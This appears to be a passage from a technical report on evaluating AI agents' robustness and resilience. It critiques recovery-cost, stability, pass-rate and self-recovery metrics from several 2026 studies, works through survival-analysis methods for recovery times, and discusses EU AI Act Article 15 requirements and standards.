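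Some of these agents were also trained with reinforcement learning. *CREATE* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how robots often combine a language model that plans with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Among agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists EvoCUA-32B as strengthened by reinforcement learning. It also classes UI-TARS-1.5-7B, but not Qwen3.5-9B, as specially trained for computer use. The ten household systems in *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* mostly differ in how they organize a planner's reasoning and feedback, and the paper doesn't report how each was trained.

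For a tester, the main difference is that most of these tasks give only a pass or a fail at the end. Without a reward curve that falls and rises, the tester has to look for other evidence of recovery.

### Recovery cost

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* looks for it in the agent's effort. The study used 400 simulated household tasks, in which agents find, handle and carry objects, and disturbed the surroundings and the wording of the instructions. Recovery cost is the extra work an agent does after a disruption, relative to the work it still had to do:

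$$C_{rec} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{t=t_d}^{t_r} \frac{\Delta\tau_t}{\tau^*_t}\, g_t$$

The sum runs from t_d, when the agent leaves its normal course, to t_r, when it is making acceptable progress again. W is the work that normally remains at t_d. The fraction compares the time a step took with its normal time, and g_t measures how unusual the agent's effort was. Normal values come from reference runs at the same stage of the same kind of task.

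The effort g_t combines extra planning, extra physical work, and what the study calls state debt (lost progress and added risk). It scales each excess by how much that quantity varies in normal runs. In the simplest case, 20% more planning than usual counts as 4 if planning normally varies by 5%, but as 1 if it varies by 20%. A recovery cost of 36 therefore doesn't mean the agent did 36 times the remaining work.

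Suppose a robot can't find a cup and searches for four steps, each taking twice the normal time, with g_t = 3. The sum is 4 × 2 × 3 = 24. If 12 units of work remained, the cost is 2, but if only 4 remained, it is 6. The same search costs three times as much near the end of the task, so systems are only comparable if the disturbances reach them at similar stages. (The apple-game score had the opposite bias, since a later disturbance improved it.)

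Among successful runs, disturbances roughly tripled the average recovery cost, from 11.6 to 36.3. That is a rise of 24.7, but the paper's abstract gives 25.2. Rounding could explain a gap of at most 0.1, so the abstract's figure either comes from a different set of runs or is a mistake.

The formula counts effort above the normal level and ignores effort below it, so ordinary variation can only add to the cost. This is why the cost is 11.6 even without any disturbance. The 36.3 includes some of this background, so the rise from 11.6 to 36.3 is a better measure of the disturbances' effect.

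### Stability and stress capacity

The study's measure of stability isn't a count of changed actions, as it was for the power-grid agent. It is the largest change in how smoothly a run goes, per unit of disturbance:

$$\beta = \max \frac{|\ell_{disturbed} - \ell_{undisturbed}|}{\text{size of the disturbance}}$$

The score ℓ is high when a run's prospects keep alternating between good and bad. A neural network estimates those prospects at each step, like a critic in reinforcement learning, but it is used only to evaluate the agent. If a disturbance of size 0.2 raises ℓ from 0.50 to 0.56, the ratio of the change in ℓ to the size of the disturbance is 0.3. Lower values of β mean greater stability. Rewording instructions without changing their meaning gave a β of 0.32.

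Because β is a maximum, testing more disturbances can raise it but never lower it. A language model's output is also often partly random, so two runs with the same instruction can differ. Dividing that difference by a very small disturbance produces a large β even if the disturbance had no effect. Repeating the undisturbed runs would show how much of β is due to chance.

Stress capacity is the highest severity, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which a system still meets five minimum requirements, which cover progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety. The study expresses each requirement as a ratio that is at least 1 when the system meets it. The system passes if the average of the K lowest ratios is at least 1.

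This average can hide a failure. Suppose the ratios are 0.8, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5. With K = 2 the average is 0.95 and the system fails, but with K = 3 it is 1.03 and the system passes, although it still violates the first requirement. The study also defines a stricter check that uses only the lowest ratio, and I would want that check for a safety limit.

### Ten systems compared

| System | Recovery cost | β | Stress capacity | Success rate |
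|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 | 38.5% |
| CoPAL | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 | 55.8% |
| AgentEvolver | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 | 48.8% |
| CLARE | 21.6 | 0.344 | 0.72 | 28.4% |
| Baseline | 25.0 | 0.200 | 0.79 | 53.0% |
| SMART-LLM | 28.2 | 0.339 | 0.40 | 55.7% |
| CycleVLA | 35.5 | 0.400 | 0.72 | 22.2% |
| SayCan | 38.5 | 0.283 | 0.78 | 57.0% |
| InnerMono | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 | 49.5% |
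| Reflexion | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 | 56.3% |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeed almost equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost is 4.8 times as high, a difference that success rates alone don't show. CoPAL is still slower on average, taking 4,846 simulation steps to Reflexion's 4,390. If each system's normal level comes from its own runs, a system that is usually slow can do more work before any of it counts as extra.

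ReAct has the lowest recovery cost but succeeds in only 38.5% of tasks. Recovery cost is summed until a run recovers, so it is undefined for runs that never do, and ReAct's average may consist mainly of easy recoveries. Blackouts probably distorted the power-grid agent's recovery times in the same way.

The study concludes that the aspects of resilience trade off, partly because no system is best at all of them. That result would also be likely if the aspects were unrelated. If three rankings of ten systems are unrelated, the chance that the same system comes first in all three is 1 in 100. The rankings in the table do look unrelated, with rank correlations of about −0.01 between recovery cost and β, 0.03 between recovery cost and stress capacity, and 0.15 between β and stress capacity.

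A second experiment is better evidence, because it modified an agent to improve one aspect and measured the others:

| Aim of the modification | Recovery cost | β | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper recovery | 59.1 → 33.7 | 0.683 → 0.687 | 0.887 → 0.819 |
| Greater stability | 51.0 → 43.0 | 0.679 → 0.677 | 0.903 → 0.750 |
| Greater stress tolerance | 36.7 → 99.6 | 0.692 → 0.637 | 0.833 → 0.917 |

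Each modification made at least one measure worse. The clearest case is the third, which interrupts an agent that keeps waiting without making progress. Completion rose and recovery cost nearly tripled, though some of that increase may come from difficult tasks that the agent previously failed and now finishes. The second modification hardly changed β, its main target, and completion fell by 17%, so it looks more like an unsuccessful repair than a trade-off. The table has no margins of error, and the unmodified agent's recovery cost ranged from 36.7 to 59.1 across the three tests.

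### The judge and the thresholds

In this study, a language model judge rates the agent's progress, good sense and efficiency, based on the instruction, the agent's actions and the simulator's feedback. These ratings help train the network that estimates a run's prospects, so they affect β directly. They also affect stress capacity, since one of its five requirements is a limit on instability. Recovery cost comes mainly from system logs, so its rise from 11.6 to 36.3 probably depends on the judge much less than the other results do.

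Stress capacity depends most on human choices, such as the limit on recovery cost. If that limit is 20, then at the averages in the table CoPAL's ratio is 1.7 and InnerMono clearly fails at 0.46. If the limit is 50, InnerMono passes at 1.15. The paper leaves the implementation details to its code repository. Testers could check the results without new runs by rescoring the recorded ones with a different judge and with stricter and looser thresholds.

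The study also reports similar profiles for three underlying language models and suggests that resilience depends on the whole system, not just on model size. That may be right, but all three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

### Returning a computer to an earlier state

Bang and colleagues measured recovery by whether an agent could undo a mistake on a computer. They built the tests from tasks that the agent had already completed on Linux or Windows, keeping only those that succeeded in all three replays of the agent's actions. They then replayed each run up to a chosen step and told the same model to go off course, usually for one action, or for five in a harder version. They kept the case if the task now failed.

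The agent then had a limited number of steps to return to the state before the mistake. The researchers replayed the rest of the original actions from wherever the agent had stopped. The agent passed if these actions completed the task and its final screenshot was nearly identical to the original. The replay can reveal differences that a screenshot doesn't show, such as a change in a hidden settings file.

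People agreed with this test more often than with simpler versions of it. But in the 50 cases where the test and GPT-5.4 acting as judge gave different results, people agreed with the test only 54% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

Without an instruction to recover, agents rarely passed on Linux:

| Model | Passed, up to 2 steps allowed | Passed, up to 10 steps allowed |
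|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

Bang and colleagues see this as a failure to recover, but the three best models oddly did worse with more time, and the test itself may be responsible. An agent without the instruction is still trying to finish the task. If it corrects a wrong font in one step and spends the other nine making progress, it is no longer in the earlier state. Replaying the old actions on top of its new work may then ruin the result, and the test would count a successful repair as a failure. Letting the agent continue and checking whether it completes the task would avoid this.

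When the researchers explicitly told agents to restore the earlier state, the pass rate rose by an average of 17.9 percentage points across the two operating systems. They conclude that agents have the ability but seldom use it. But the instruction gave agents substantial help, because it revealed that something had gone wrong and included a screenshot of the state to restore.

### Weak recovery in specially trained models

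EvoCUA-32B gained little from the instruction. On Linux, after a one-action mistake, it passed in 0% to 4.4% of cases, depending on its settings, compared with 26.7% to 31.7% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Success on ordinary tasks was a poor guide to recovery here, since EvoCUA-32B completed 54.9% of them and UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 17.3%.

Bang and colleagues suggest that extensive training on runs that go straight to the goal weakens a model's ability to backtrack. This is plausible, since such runs contain few mistakes. But the evidence comes from only two specially trained models, one of which recovers in more than a quarter of cases when told to. EvoCUA-32B also did better elsewhere, passing 14% to 20% of the Windows tests and up to 20.6% of the Linux tests with five-action mistakes. The obvious next test is to compare EvoCUA-32B with the model it was trained from.

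The models also had different tests, because each model's tests started from its own successful runs. Presentation software accounted for 38% of EvoCUA-32B's Linux cases and the Chrome browser for none, compared with 13% and 25% of UI-TARS-1.5-7B's. Some of the gap between the models could come from this difference in software.

A failed attempt to recover from an error might leave an agent worse off. Bang and colleagues added a program that watched for errors during ordinary tasks and, when it found one, told the agent to go back. Success rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 38.8% to 41.6% for Qwen3.5-9B, but fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA-32B and from 17.3% to 15.7% for UI-TARS-1.5-7B. These results fit this idea, but each figure averages only two runs, and the changes (1.5 to 3.3 percentage points) are similar in size to the variation between runs.

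### Mistakes that nobody points out

In real use, an agent has to notice its own mistakes. In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 runs in which six agents had failed without any deliberate disturbance. They located the action that caused each failure, then had agents take over from 2,250 starting points up to 25 steps after those actions, without warning them that anything was wrong.

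The best agents noticed the mistake in at most 44.0% of cases and completed the task in at least one of three attempts in at most 25.5%. Most of the mistakes (78.1%) became visible only three or more steps after they happened, with a median delay of 17 steps. One-action mistakes like those in the main test by Bang and colleagues are therefore unusually recent. An agent that keeps only its last 20 screenshots may no longer have the one that shows what it did wrong.

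Hu and colleagues also report that the model Kimi-K3 solves 66.9% of ordinary tasks from the start but notices at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. They take this as proof that success on ordinary tasks doesn't imply recovery from errors. However, the failed runs come from longer workflows, typically made by joining three ordinary tasks, and the second figure measures how often the model notices errors rather than how often it completes tasks. It would be fairer to compare the agent's completion rate after a mistake with its rate in reference runs of the same workflows.

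After Hu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 8,600 examples of recovery, it detected 35.2% of mistakes, up from 19.9%, and completed more ordinary tasks. This suggests that the main factor is whether the training examples contain mistakes and repairs, which fits the explanation for EvoCUA-32B's weakness.

### The self-recovery rate

A much simpler measure is the share of tasks in which an agent corrects itself. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, include it in their compendium of metrics under the name Multi-step Task Resilience:

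$$MTR = \frac{\text{tasks with successful self-recovery}}{\text{all multi-step tasks}} \times 100$$

This metric divides the number of tasks in which the agent corrects a mistake by the total number of tasks, so an agent can score higher by making more mistakes. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. Agent A makes a mistake in 10 and corrects all of them, while agent B makes a mistake in 60 and corrects 30. Agent A scores 10% and agent B scores 30%, although agent B leaves 30 tasks uncorrected and agent A leaves none. An agent that never makes a mistake scores 0. Dividing by the number of tasks with a mistake instead gives 100% for agent A and 50% for agent B, which is much closer to what most people would mean by recovery.

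The measure comes from *Towards Outcome-Oriented, Task-Agnostic Evaluation of AI Agents* (AlShikh, Ali and colleagues, 2025), which reports rates between 23.3% and 28.8% for four kinds of agent. AlShikh and colleagues generated the data from statistical distributions rather than by testing agents, so the rates can't serve as a benchmark for real agents. They chose the distributions for each kind of agent based on published work and expert opinion.

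Even with a better denominator, the rate counts a quick correction the same as a long one, so it would miss a difference like the one between CoPAL and Reflexion. It also gives full credit to an agent that fixes its mistake by deleting something the user needed. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark built from agents' own mistakes, separately scores whether the agent corrected the error, preserved what it was supposed to protect, disclosed the problem and completed the task. It starts every agent from the same saved state and records whether the error can be fixed at all, so a tester can avoid blaming an agent for failing to undo something irreversible.

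## Reporting robustness and resilience together

Comparing agents on both robustness and resilience requires comparable tests. Two studies can both report a recovery time of 500 steps but measure very different things. On the power grid, 500 steps take about 42 hours, and false measurements keep arriving throughout. For an agent that relearns, recovery can mean 500 rounds of training after the disturbance has stopped.

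### How the studies differ

| Study | Target of the disturbance | Does it end? | Reference | Time scale | How failure counts | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tjhay and colleagues, power grid | Measurements | New ones keep arriving until the run ends | Same agent, undisturbed | Five-minute steps | A blackout ends the run and shortens survival time | Several |
| Li and colleagues, teams | Observations, actions or surroundings | Yes, before the resilience run | None subtracted | Steps | Only through a lower return | Two |
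| Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, apple game | Apples or membership of the group | Yes | Undisturbed runs of the same kind of group | Steps or rounds | Only through a lower score | One |
| Zhang, Su and Li, relearning | Learning signal | Yes | Best return before the disturbance | Training updates | Described case by case | Win counts on two measures |
| Alshammari and Bennis, communicating agents | Payoffs | No, the change is permanent | Each method's own steady level | Steps | Infinite recovery time | Several |
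| *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, household tasks | Surroundings or instructions | Depends on the disturbance | Undisturbed runs at the same stage of similar tasks | Simulation steps | Lower success rate, no recovery cost | Several |
| Bang and colleagues, computer use | The agent's own actions | Yes | The state before the mistake | Up to 10 actions | Counts as not passed | One pass rate |

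The most important difference is whether the disturbance ends before recovery begins. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the teams started from a state that the disturbance had produced, but nothing disturbed them while they recovered. The power-grid agent had to regain its reward while its measurements were still wrong, so its recovery times partly measure robustness.

The choice of reference can also make a drop appear when the disturbance didn't cause one. Zhang, Su and Li picked checkpoints where the agent had scored highly and measured each collapse from the highest return. Evaluation returns are noisy, so some of those high scores were probably luck, and the next evaluation would tend to be lower even without a disturbance. Comparing the agent with a copy trained without the disturbance would show how much of the drop would have happened anyway.

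In some of these studies, a failure is hard to see in the results. For example, the recovery phase used for the apple-game score ends when the group should have settled, whether or not it has, so a group that never recovers still gets a score.

### Designing the test

For the power-grid agent, for example, a better test runs each scenario twice with the same seeds, once without a disturbance and once with it. Either run can end in a blackout, so the tester should record the outcomes in pairs. Suppose 30 of 100 disturbed runs and 10 of 100 undisturbed runs end in a blackout. If the 10 scenarios that black out without the disturbance also black out with it, the disturbance caused 20 blackouts and prevented none. If none of them do, it caused 30 and prevented 10. The net increase is the same, but in the second case the agent's survival depends much more on chance.

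The disturbance needs a fixed start and end in each scenario. It could begin at step 2,000 and last one day (288 steps), after which the agent receives true measurements for a week (2,016 steps). The starting time should vary between scenarios, because a fault during the evening peak in demand may do more damage than one at night. Every agent should face the same set of starting times.

Severity is harder to control than duration. In the study by Tjhay and colleagues, a random fault lasts six steps on average and affects one reading, setting it to zero with 20% probability and otherwise multiplying it by a random factor. The percentage setting is the chance of a new fault at each step, so about six readings are wrong at any moment at 100% and about one at 20%. The gradient-based source alters every reading at every step, but by no more than 10%. The learned source has the same 10% limit for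 some of its disturbances, but it can also replace readings with zero or a very large number.

The disturbances from these sources therefore differ in size, frequency and timing. The learned source did the most damage, but the study doesn't show how much of that damage came from good timing. A fairer comparison would give a random source the same false readings, equally often, so that the two sources differed only in timing.

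The tester also has to set the tolerance, the time an agent must stay within it to count as recovered, and a deadline for recovery before looking at any results. Physical limits can supply some of these numbers. On the simulated grid, a line disconnects after three steps above its thermal limit, so an agent that takes an hour to clear an overload is too late. Reward has no such natural deadline, so the operator has to choose one.

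A tolerance for reward also has to allow for harmless fluctuations, since the power-grid agent's reward swung both above and below that of the reference run. Averaging the gap over a day would remove much of the daily cycle, but the tester could then no longer measure a recovery that takes only a few hours.

### What to record in each run

The basic record for each pair is whether the agent survived, how many of its actions the disturbance changed, and how much reward it lost. The tester should count changed actions by querying the policy twice in the same state.

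Unnecessary actions should be measured separately, because they often add costs even when the agent keeps its reward. Tjhay and colleagues' published formula for reward per action divides the total reward by the number of steps on which the agent did something, not by the length of the run. Under random faults, reward per action fell much further than total reward, because the agent took more actions to earn roughly the same amount. Under the gradient-based source, reward per action rose to more than 120% of its normal level.

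The tester can split the lost reward into the loss during the disturbance and the loss after it. After a blackout, however, the loss depends on how long the test continues. If the reference agent earns 1 point per step and a blackout occurs at the end of the disturbance, the loss is 2,016 points when the test continues for one week and 4,032 when it continues for two. It is clearer to report blackouts separately and calculate losses only from surviving runs. When comparing two agents, the tester should use only the scenarios that both survived, because otherwise an agent that fails in all the hard scenarios is judged only on the easy ones.

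Recovery rates can mislead for a similar reason. Suppose two agents face the same 100 disturbances, 60 mild and 40 severe. Agent A stays within the tolerance in all the mild cases, drops below it in all the severe ones, and recovers from 20 of those by the deadline. Agent B drops below the tolerance every time and recovers by the deadline in all 60 mild cases and 10 severe ones. Agent A's recovery rate is 50% (20 of 40 drops) and agent B's is 70% (70 of 100), although agent A did better against both kinds of disturbance. The share of all 100 runs in which the agent is within the tolerance at the deadline ranks them correctly, with 80% for agent A and 70% for agent B.

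### Why a median of 40 steps misleads

Suppose an agent drops below the tolerance in each of 100 disturbed runs. It fails in 30 of them and recovers in 60, with a median recovery time of 40 steps. In the other 10, it is still below the tolerance when the test ends, 200 steps after the drop began.

A report that this agent has a median recovery time of 40 steps would be accurate for the 60 runs that recovered, but a reader would probably assume that it covers all 100. Only 30 runs had recovered by step 40. The full course of the test might look like this:

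| Steps since the drop began | Recovered | Failed | Still degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 75 |
| 40 | 30 | 18 | 52 |
| 80 | 45 | 26 | 29 |
| 100 | 50 | 28 | 22 |
| 200 | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The median recovery time across all runs is 100 steps, two and a half times the reported median. If fewer than 50 runs had recovered, the test would have been too short to determine this overall median. The share of runs that recover by a given deadline can always be calculated, and an operator can use it directly. Here it is 30% by step 40 and 60% by step 200.

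### Runs that fail and runs that don't finish

Survival analysis is a branch of statistics for measuring times until an event when some of those times are incomplete. Medical researchers use it because many patients are still alive when a study ends. The researchers know only that these patients' survival times are longer than the study, and statisticians call such times censored.

The recovery times of the 10 unfinished runs are censored at 200 steps. The final share would be 70% if the agent eventually recovered in all of them and 60% if it recovered in none. Zhang, Su and Li's checkpoint 23 is a real example of censoring. They describe its collapse as irreversible, but they show only that the agent had not recovered when training ended.

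The Kaplan–Meier estimate is the usual way to include censored times. At each point in time, it divides the number of runs that recover then by the number still under observation that had not recovered before. A run that ends before the agent recovers counts until it ends. This is useful when disturbances begin at different times in runs of fixed length, because later disturbances leave less time for recovery.

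The method assumes that the runs that leave would have had the same prospects as those that remain. A time limit set in advance usually satisfies this assumption, but a tester who stops runs because they look hopeless would violate it. Treating blackouts as censored also violates it, because an agent can't recover after a blackout. If the tester did this with the 30 failures in the table, the estimated share of recovered runs at step 200 would be

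$$1 - \frac{85}{100}\times\frac{60}{75}\times\frac{37}{52}\times\frac{24}{29}\times\frac{12}{22} \approx 0.78$$

Each fraction covers one row of the table. Its denominator is the number of runs still degraded at the start of the interval, and its numerator is how many of those didn't recover during it. The estimate is higher than the actual share of 60% because it assumes that the failed runs would have recovered as often as the others.

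Statisticians call failure a competing risk here, meaning an event that rules out the one they are measuring. The cumulative incidence function takes it into account:

$$F(t) = \sum_{t_i \le t} S(t_{i-1})\,\frac{d_i}{n_i}$$

Here d_i is the number of runs that recover at time t_i, and n_i is the number still degraded and under observation just before then. S(t_{i−1}) is the estimated share of all runs that had neither recovered nor failed by the previous time. For the table, the sum is

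$$1 \times \frac{15}{100} + 0.75 \times \frac{15}{75} + 0.52 \times \frac{15}{52} + 0.29 \times \frac{5}{29} + 0.22 \times \frac{10}{22} = 0.60$$

The same calculation for failures gives 0.30. Simple counting gives the same answers here because the tester followed every run for up to 200 steps. The formula is needed when the tester follows some runs for fewer steps.

The average time spent outside the tolerance, up to the deadline, is another measure that uses every run. If each recovery in the table happened in the middle of its interval, the 60 recovered runs took 57.5 steps on average. Counting the other 40 runs as 200 steps each gives an overall average of about 115. This average can be calculated even when most runs never recover, and it rises if recoveries turn into failures. However, it treats a blackout the same as a recovery at step 201, so it should appear next to the number of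 failures.

### How many runs are enough

For 60 recoveries and 30 failures in 100 runs, the 95% confidence intervals are 50% to 69% for the recovery rate and 22% to 40% for the failure rate. These intervals apply to one trained agent tested in 100 independent scenarios, which is the information an operator needs when planning to install that particular agent.

Testing whether a training method produces resilient agents requires training several of them. Suppose the 100 runs come from five agents tested 20 times each. Runs of the same agent tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.2, the 100 runs contain about as much information as 21 independent ones, and the interval for recovery widens to between 39% and 78%.

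Measuring rare failures requires many more runs. Tjhay and colleagues used 35 scenarios. If an agent got through all 35 without a blackout, its true blackout rate could still be as high as 8%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence would take 299 runs without a blackout.

The tester should also repeat the comparison with other disturbances. Li and colleagues recommend disturbing observations, actions and the environment separately, and disturbing single agents as well as whole teams. Testing several levels of severity would show whether performance declines gradually or collapses. With three kinds of disturbance, three severities and 100 scenarios, the tester needs 900 disturbed runs but only 100 reference runs, since each reference run can be compared with nine disturbed ones.

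Li and colleagues' experiments took about 230,000 GPU hours, but that includes training thousands of teams. Testing one trained agent takes much less computing time, unless the disturbances include a learned adversary, which the tester should train separately for each agent.

Averaging results over different kinds of disturbance is risky. An agent that survives 99% of sensor faults and 40% of attacks averages about 70% if both count equally. That figure is far too low for an operator who expects only sensor faults, and far too high for one who expects attacks. An average makes sense only if the tester knows roughly how often each kind occurs.

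### One score or a profile

A researcher choosing among hundreds of training settings, or a buyer choosing among 20 agents, eventually needs a ranking. A single score provides one, but its formula contains a judgement about which problems matter most. Suppose two agents have these results at the deadline:

| Outcome | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | 70% | 84% |
| Still degraded | 25% | 1% |
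| Failed | 5% | 15% |

A simple score could be a weighted average of the share that survived (95% for X and 85% for Y) and the share that recovered. Agent X scores higher only if survival gets more than about 58% of the weight. The harmonic mean, as in the apple-game score, gives 0.81 for X and 0.84 for Y. Y scores higher partly because its two shares are closer together. A grid operator might still prefer X, because Y causes three times as many blackouts.

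A single score combining robustness and resilience is reasonable for ranking agents if the people affected by the ranking choose the weights before they see the results. All the agents must also face the same disturbances and be compared in the same way. If a small change in the weights reverses the order, the right conclusion is that the agents are close or suit different purposes.

A pass-or-fail decision doesn't need weights, because each measure can have its own limit and an agent passes only if it meets all of them. When testing a whole family of tasks, *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* applies the limits to a bad run instead of an average one, taking a low percentile for progress and a high percentile for costs and risks. A limit on the 90th percentile of recovery cost, for example, would rule out an agent whose recovery cost is usually low but very high in one run out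 of five.

A profile, which reports each measure separately, is better for an engineer who wants to improve an agent or match it to a job. In the household study, no system was best at everything, and modifying an agent to improve one measure could make another worse. The study therefore recommends choosing a system according to the problems it will face, giving more weight to stress capacity for difficult tasks and to stability for sensitive ones.

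Developers can also abuse a profile by advertising their agent's best result and ignoring the rest, since with ten measures most agents will be best at something. Testers can prevent this by naming the deciding measures before the test begins. For most purposes, a good approach is to exclude any agent that breaks a safety limit, rank the others by a score, and publish the full profiles so that readers can apply their own weights.

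### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act leaves most of these choices open. Article 15 (full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The article sets no numerical limit for any of these.

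In Article 15, "resilient" mostly means able to withstand faults, which is closer to what this report calls robustness. The paragraph on faults doesn't mention a return to normal performance or how long it may take. The paragraph on cybersecurity comes closer to covering recovery, because it requires, where appropriate, measures to respond to and resolve attacks as well as prevent them.

The article also allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans, which affects what a tester should test. Tjhay and colleagues have in mind an AI assistant that recommends actions to a human dispatcher, who can accept a recommendation, ask for an explanation or look for an alternative. Their experiment tested the agent alone. A dispatcher might reject some of the harmful actions, but might also approve them if the control room displays the same false measurements.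 Testing the agent with and without its safeguards would show how much of the protection comes from the agent and how much from the safeguards.

Developers of systems that continue to learn after they go into service must also reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loops. A test done before such an agent is installed covers only the first version of its policy.

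Under Article 15, the instructions for use must declare a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* points out that the technical documentation must also describe these metrics. Article 13 requires the instructions to state the level of robustness for which the provider tested the system. Neither article requires a recovery time.

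These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Paragraphs 2 to 4 of Article 15, which cover measurement and resilience, are unchanged in the amended text published by the Future of Life Institute.

According to the National Law Review, the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure. This date applies to an agent that serves as a safety component of an electricity supply or road-traffic system. AI built into products already covered by EU safety legislation has until 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

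Robots may be regulated differently because the Omnibus removed machinery from the full high-risk regime. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery regulation, and these should apply by 2 August 2028 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*). Older systems intended for public authorities, such as a city's existing traffic-control agent, have a longer transition, which FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline 2026 R2* (2026) says ends in August 2030.

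### Standards and thresholds

Tjhay and colleagues connect their robustness measures to ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard for assessing neural networks with formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of trial runs. The standard deals with four properties:

| Property | What it concerns | Closest measure for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Whether the output stays the same when the input changes | Changed actions and their similarity |
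| Sensitivity | How much the output varies when the input changes | Shift in the action probabilities |
| Relevance | How much each input affects the output | Share of disturbances to an input that change the action |
| Reachability | Which states the system can get into | Survival time |

Tjhay and colleagues link the measures for stability and reachability to the standard. They don't do this for sensitivity and relevance, though the measures listed for those two are reasonable counterparts.

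Tjhay and colleagues write that the standard applies mainly to tasks such as classification and regression, and that it provides no performance metrics for its properties. In classification, each output can be checked separately, but an agent's action affects what it observes next. Proving that an agent's choice is stable at one moment therefore doesn't show that a whole run will go well.

Survival time is a weak substitute for reachability, the property best suited to sequences of decisions. Thirty-five simulated scenarios can show only that those disturbances didn't lead to a blackout. A formal proof would establish that no permitted disturbance can, but it requires a mathematical model of the grid, and its conclusion is only as reliable as that model.

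None of the four properties directly covers recovery, but reachability could be extended to do so. It would require the agent to return to an acceptable state within a set number of steps from every state a permitted disturbance can produce, and then stay there for a set time. This is a provable version of the recovery rule by Alshammari and Bennis.

European law relies instead on harmonised standards. Once the Commission has published a reference to one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. An international standard such as ISO/IEC 24029-2 doesn't have this effect by itself. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting harmonised standards for the AI Act, including one on robustness. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the postponement partly because this work was behind schedule.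 At that time, the two bodies hoped to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test a high-risk system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined in advance to suit its purpose. A limit on the share of runs that fail, or a minimum share that recovers by a deadline, would fit this description. For critical infrastructure, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment, so the company that sells an agent may both choose the limit and decide whether the agent meets it. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but does not require it to set limits.

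It makes sense to involve people who know what a blackout or a day of degraded operation would cost, such as the decision-makers whom Tjhay and colleagues want to consult. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, surveyed AI agents in power systems, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing and communication networks. They found no standardized way to evaluate trustworthiness in any of these areas and propose graded certification like that used for aircraft and cars.

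Under such a scheme, an agent that only advises a dispatcher could have a looser limit than one that operates the grid alone. Stricter grades would require much more testing. Showing with 95% confidence that the blackout rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a blackout, ten times as many as for a limit of 1%.
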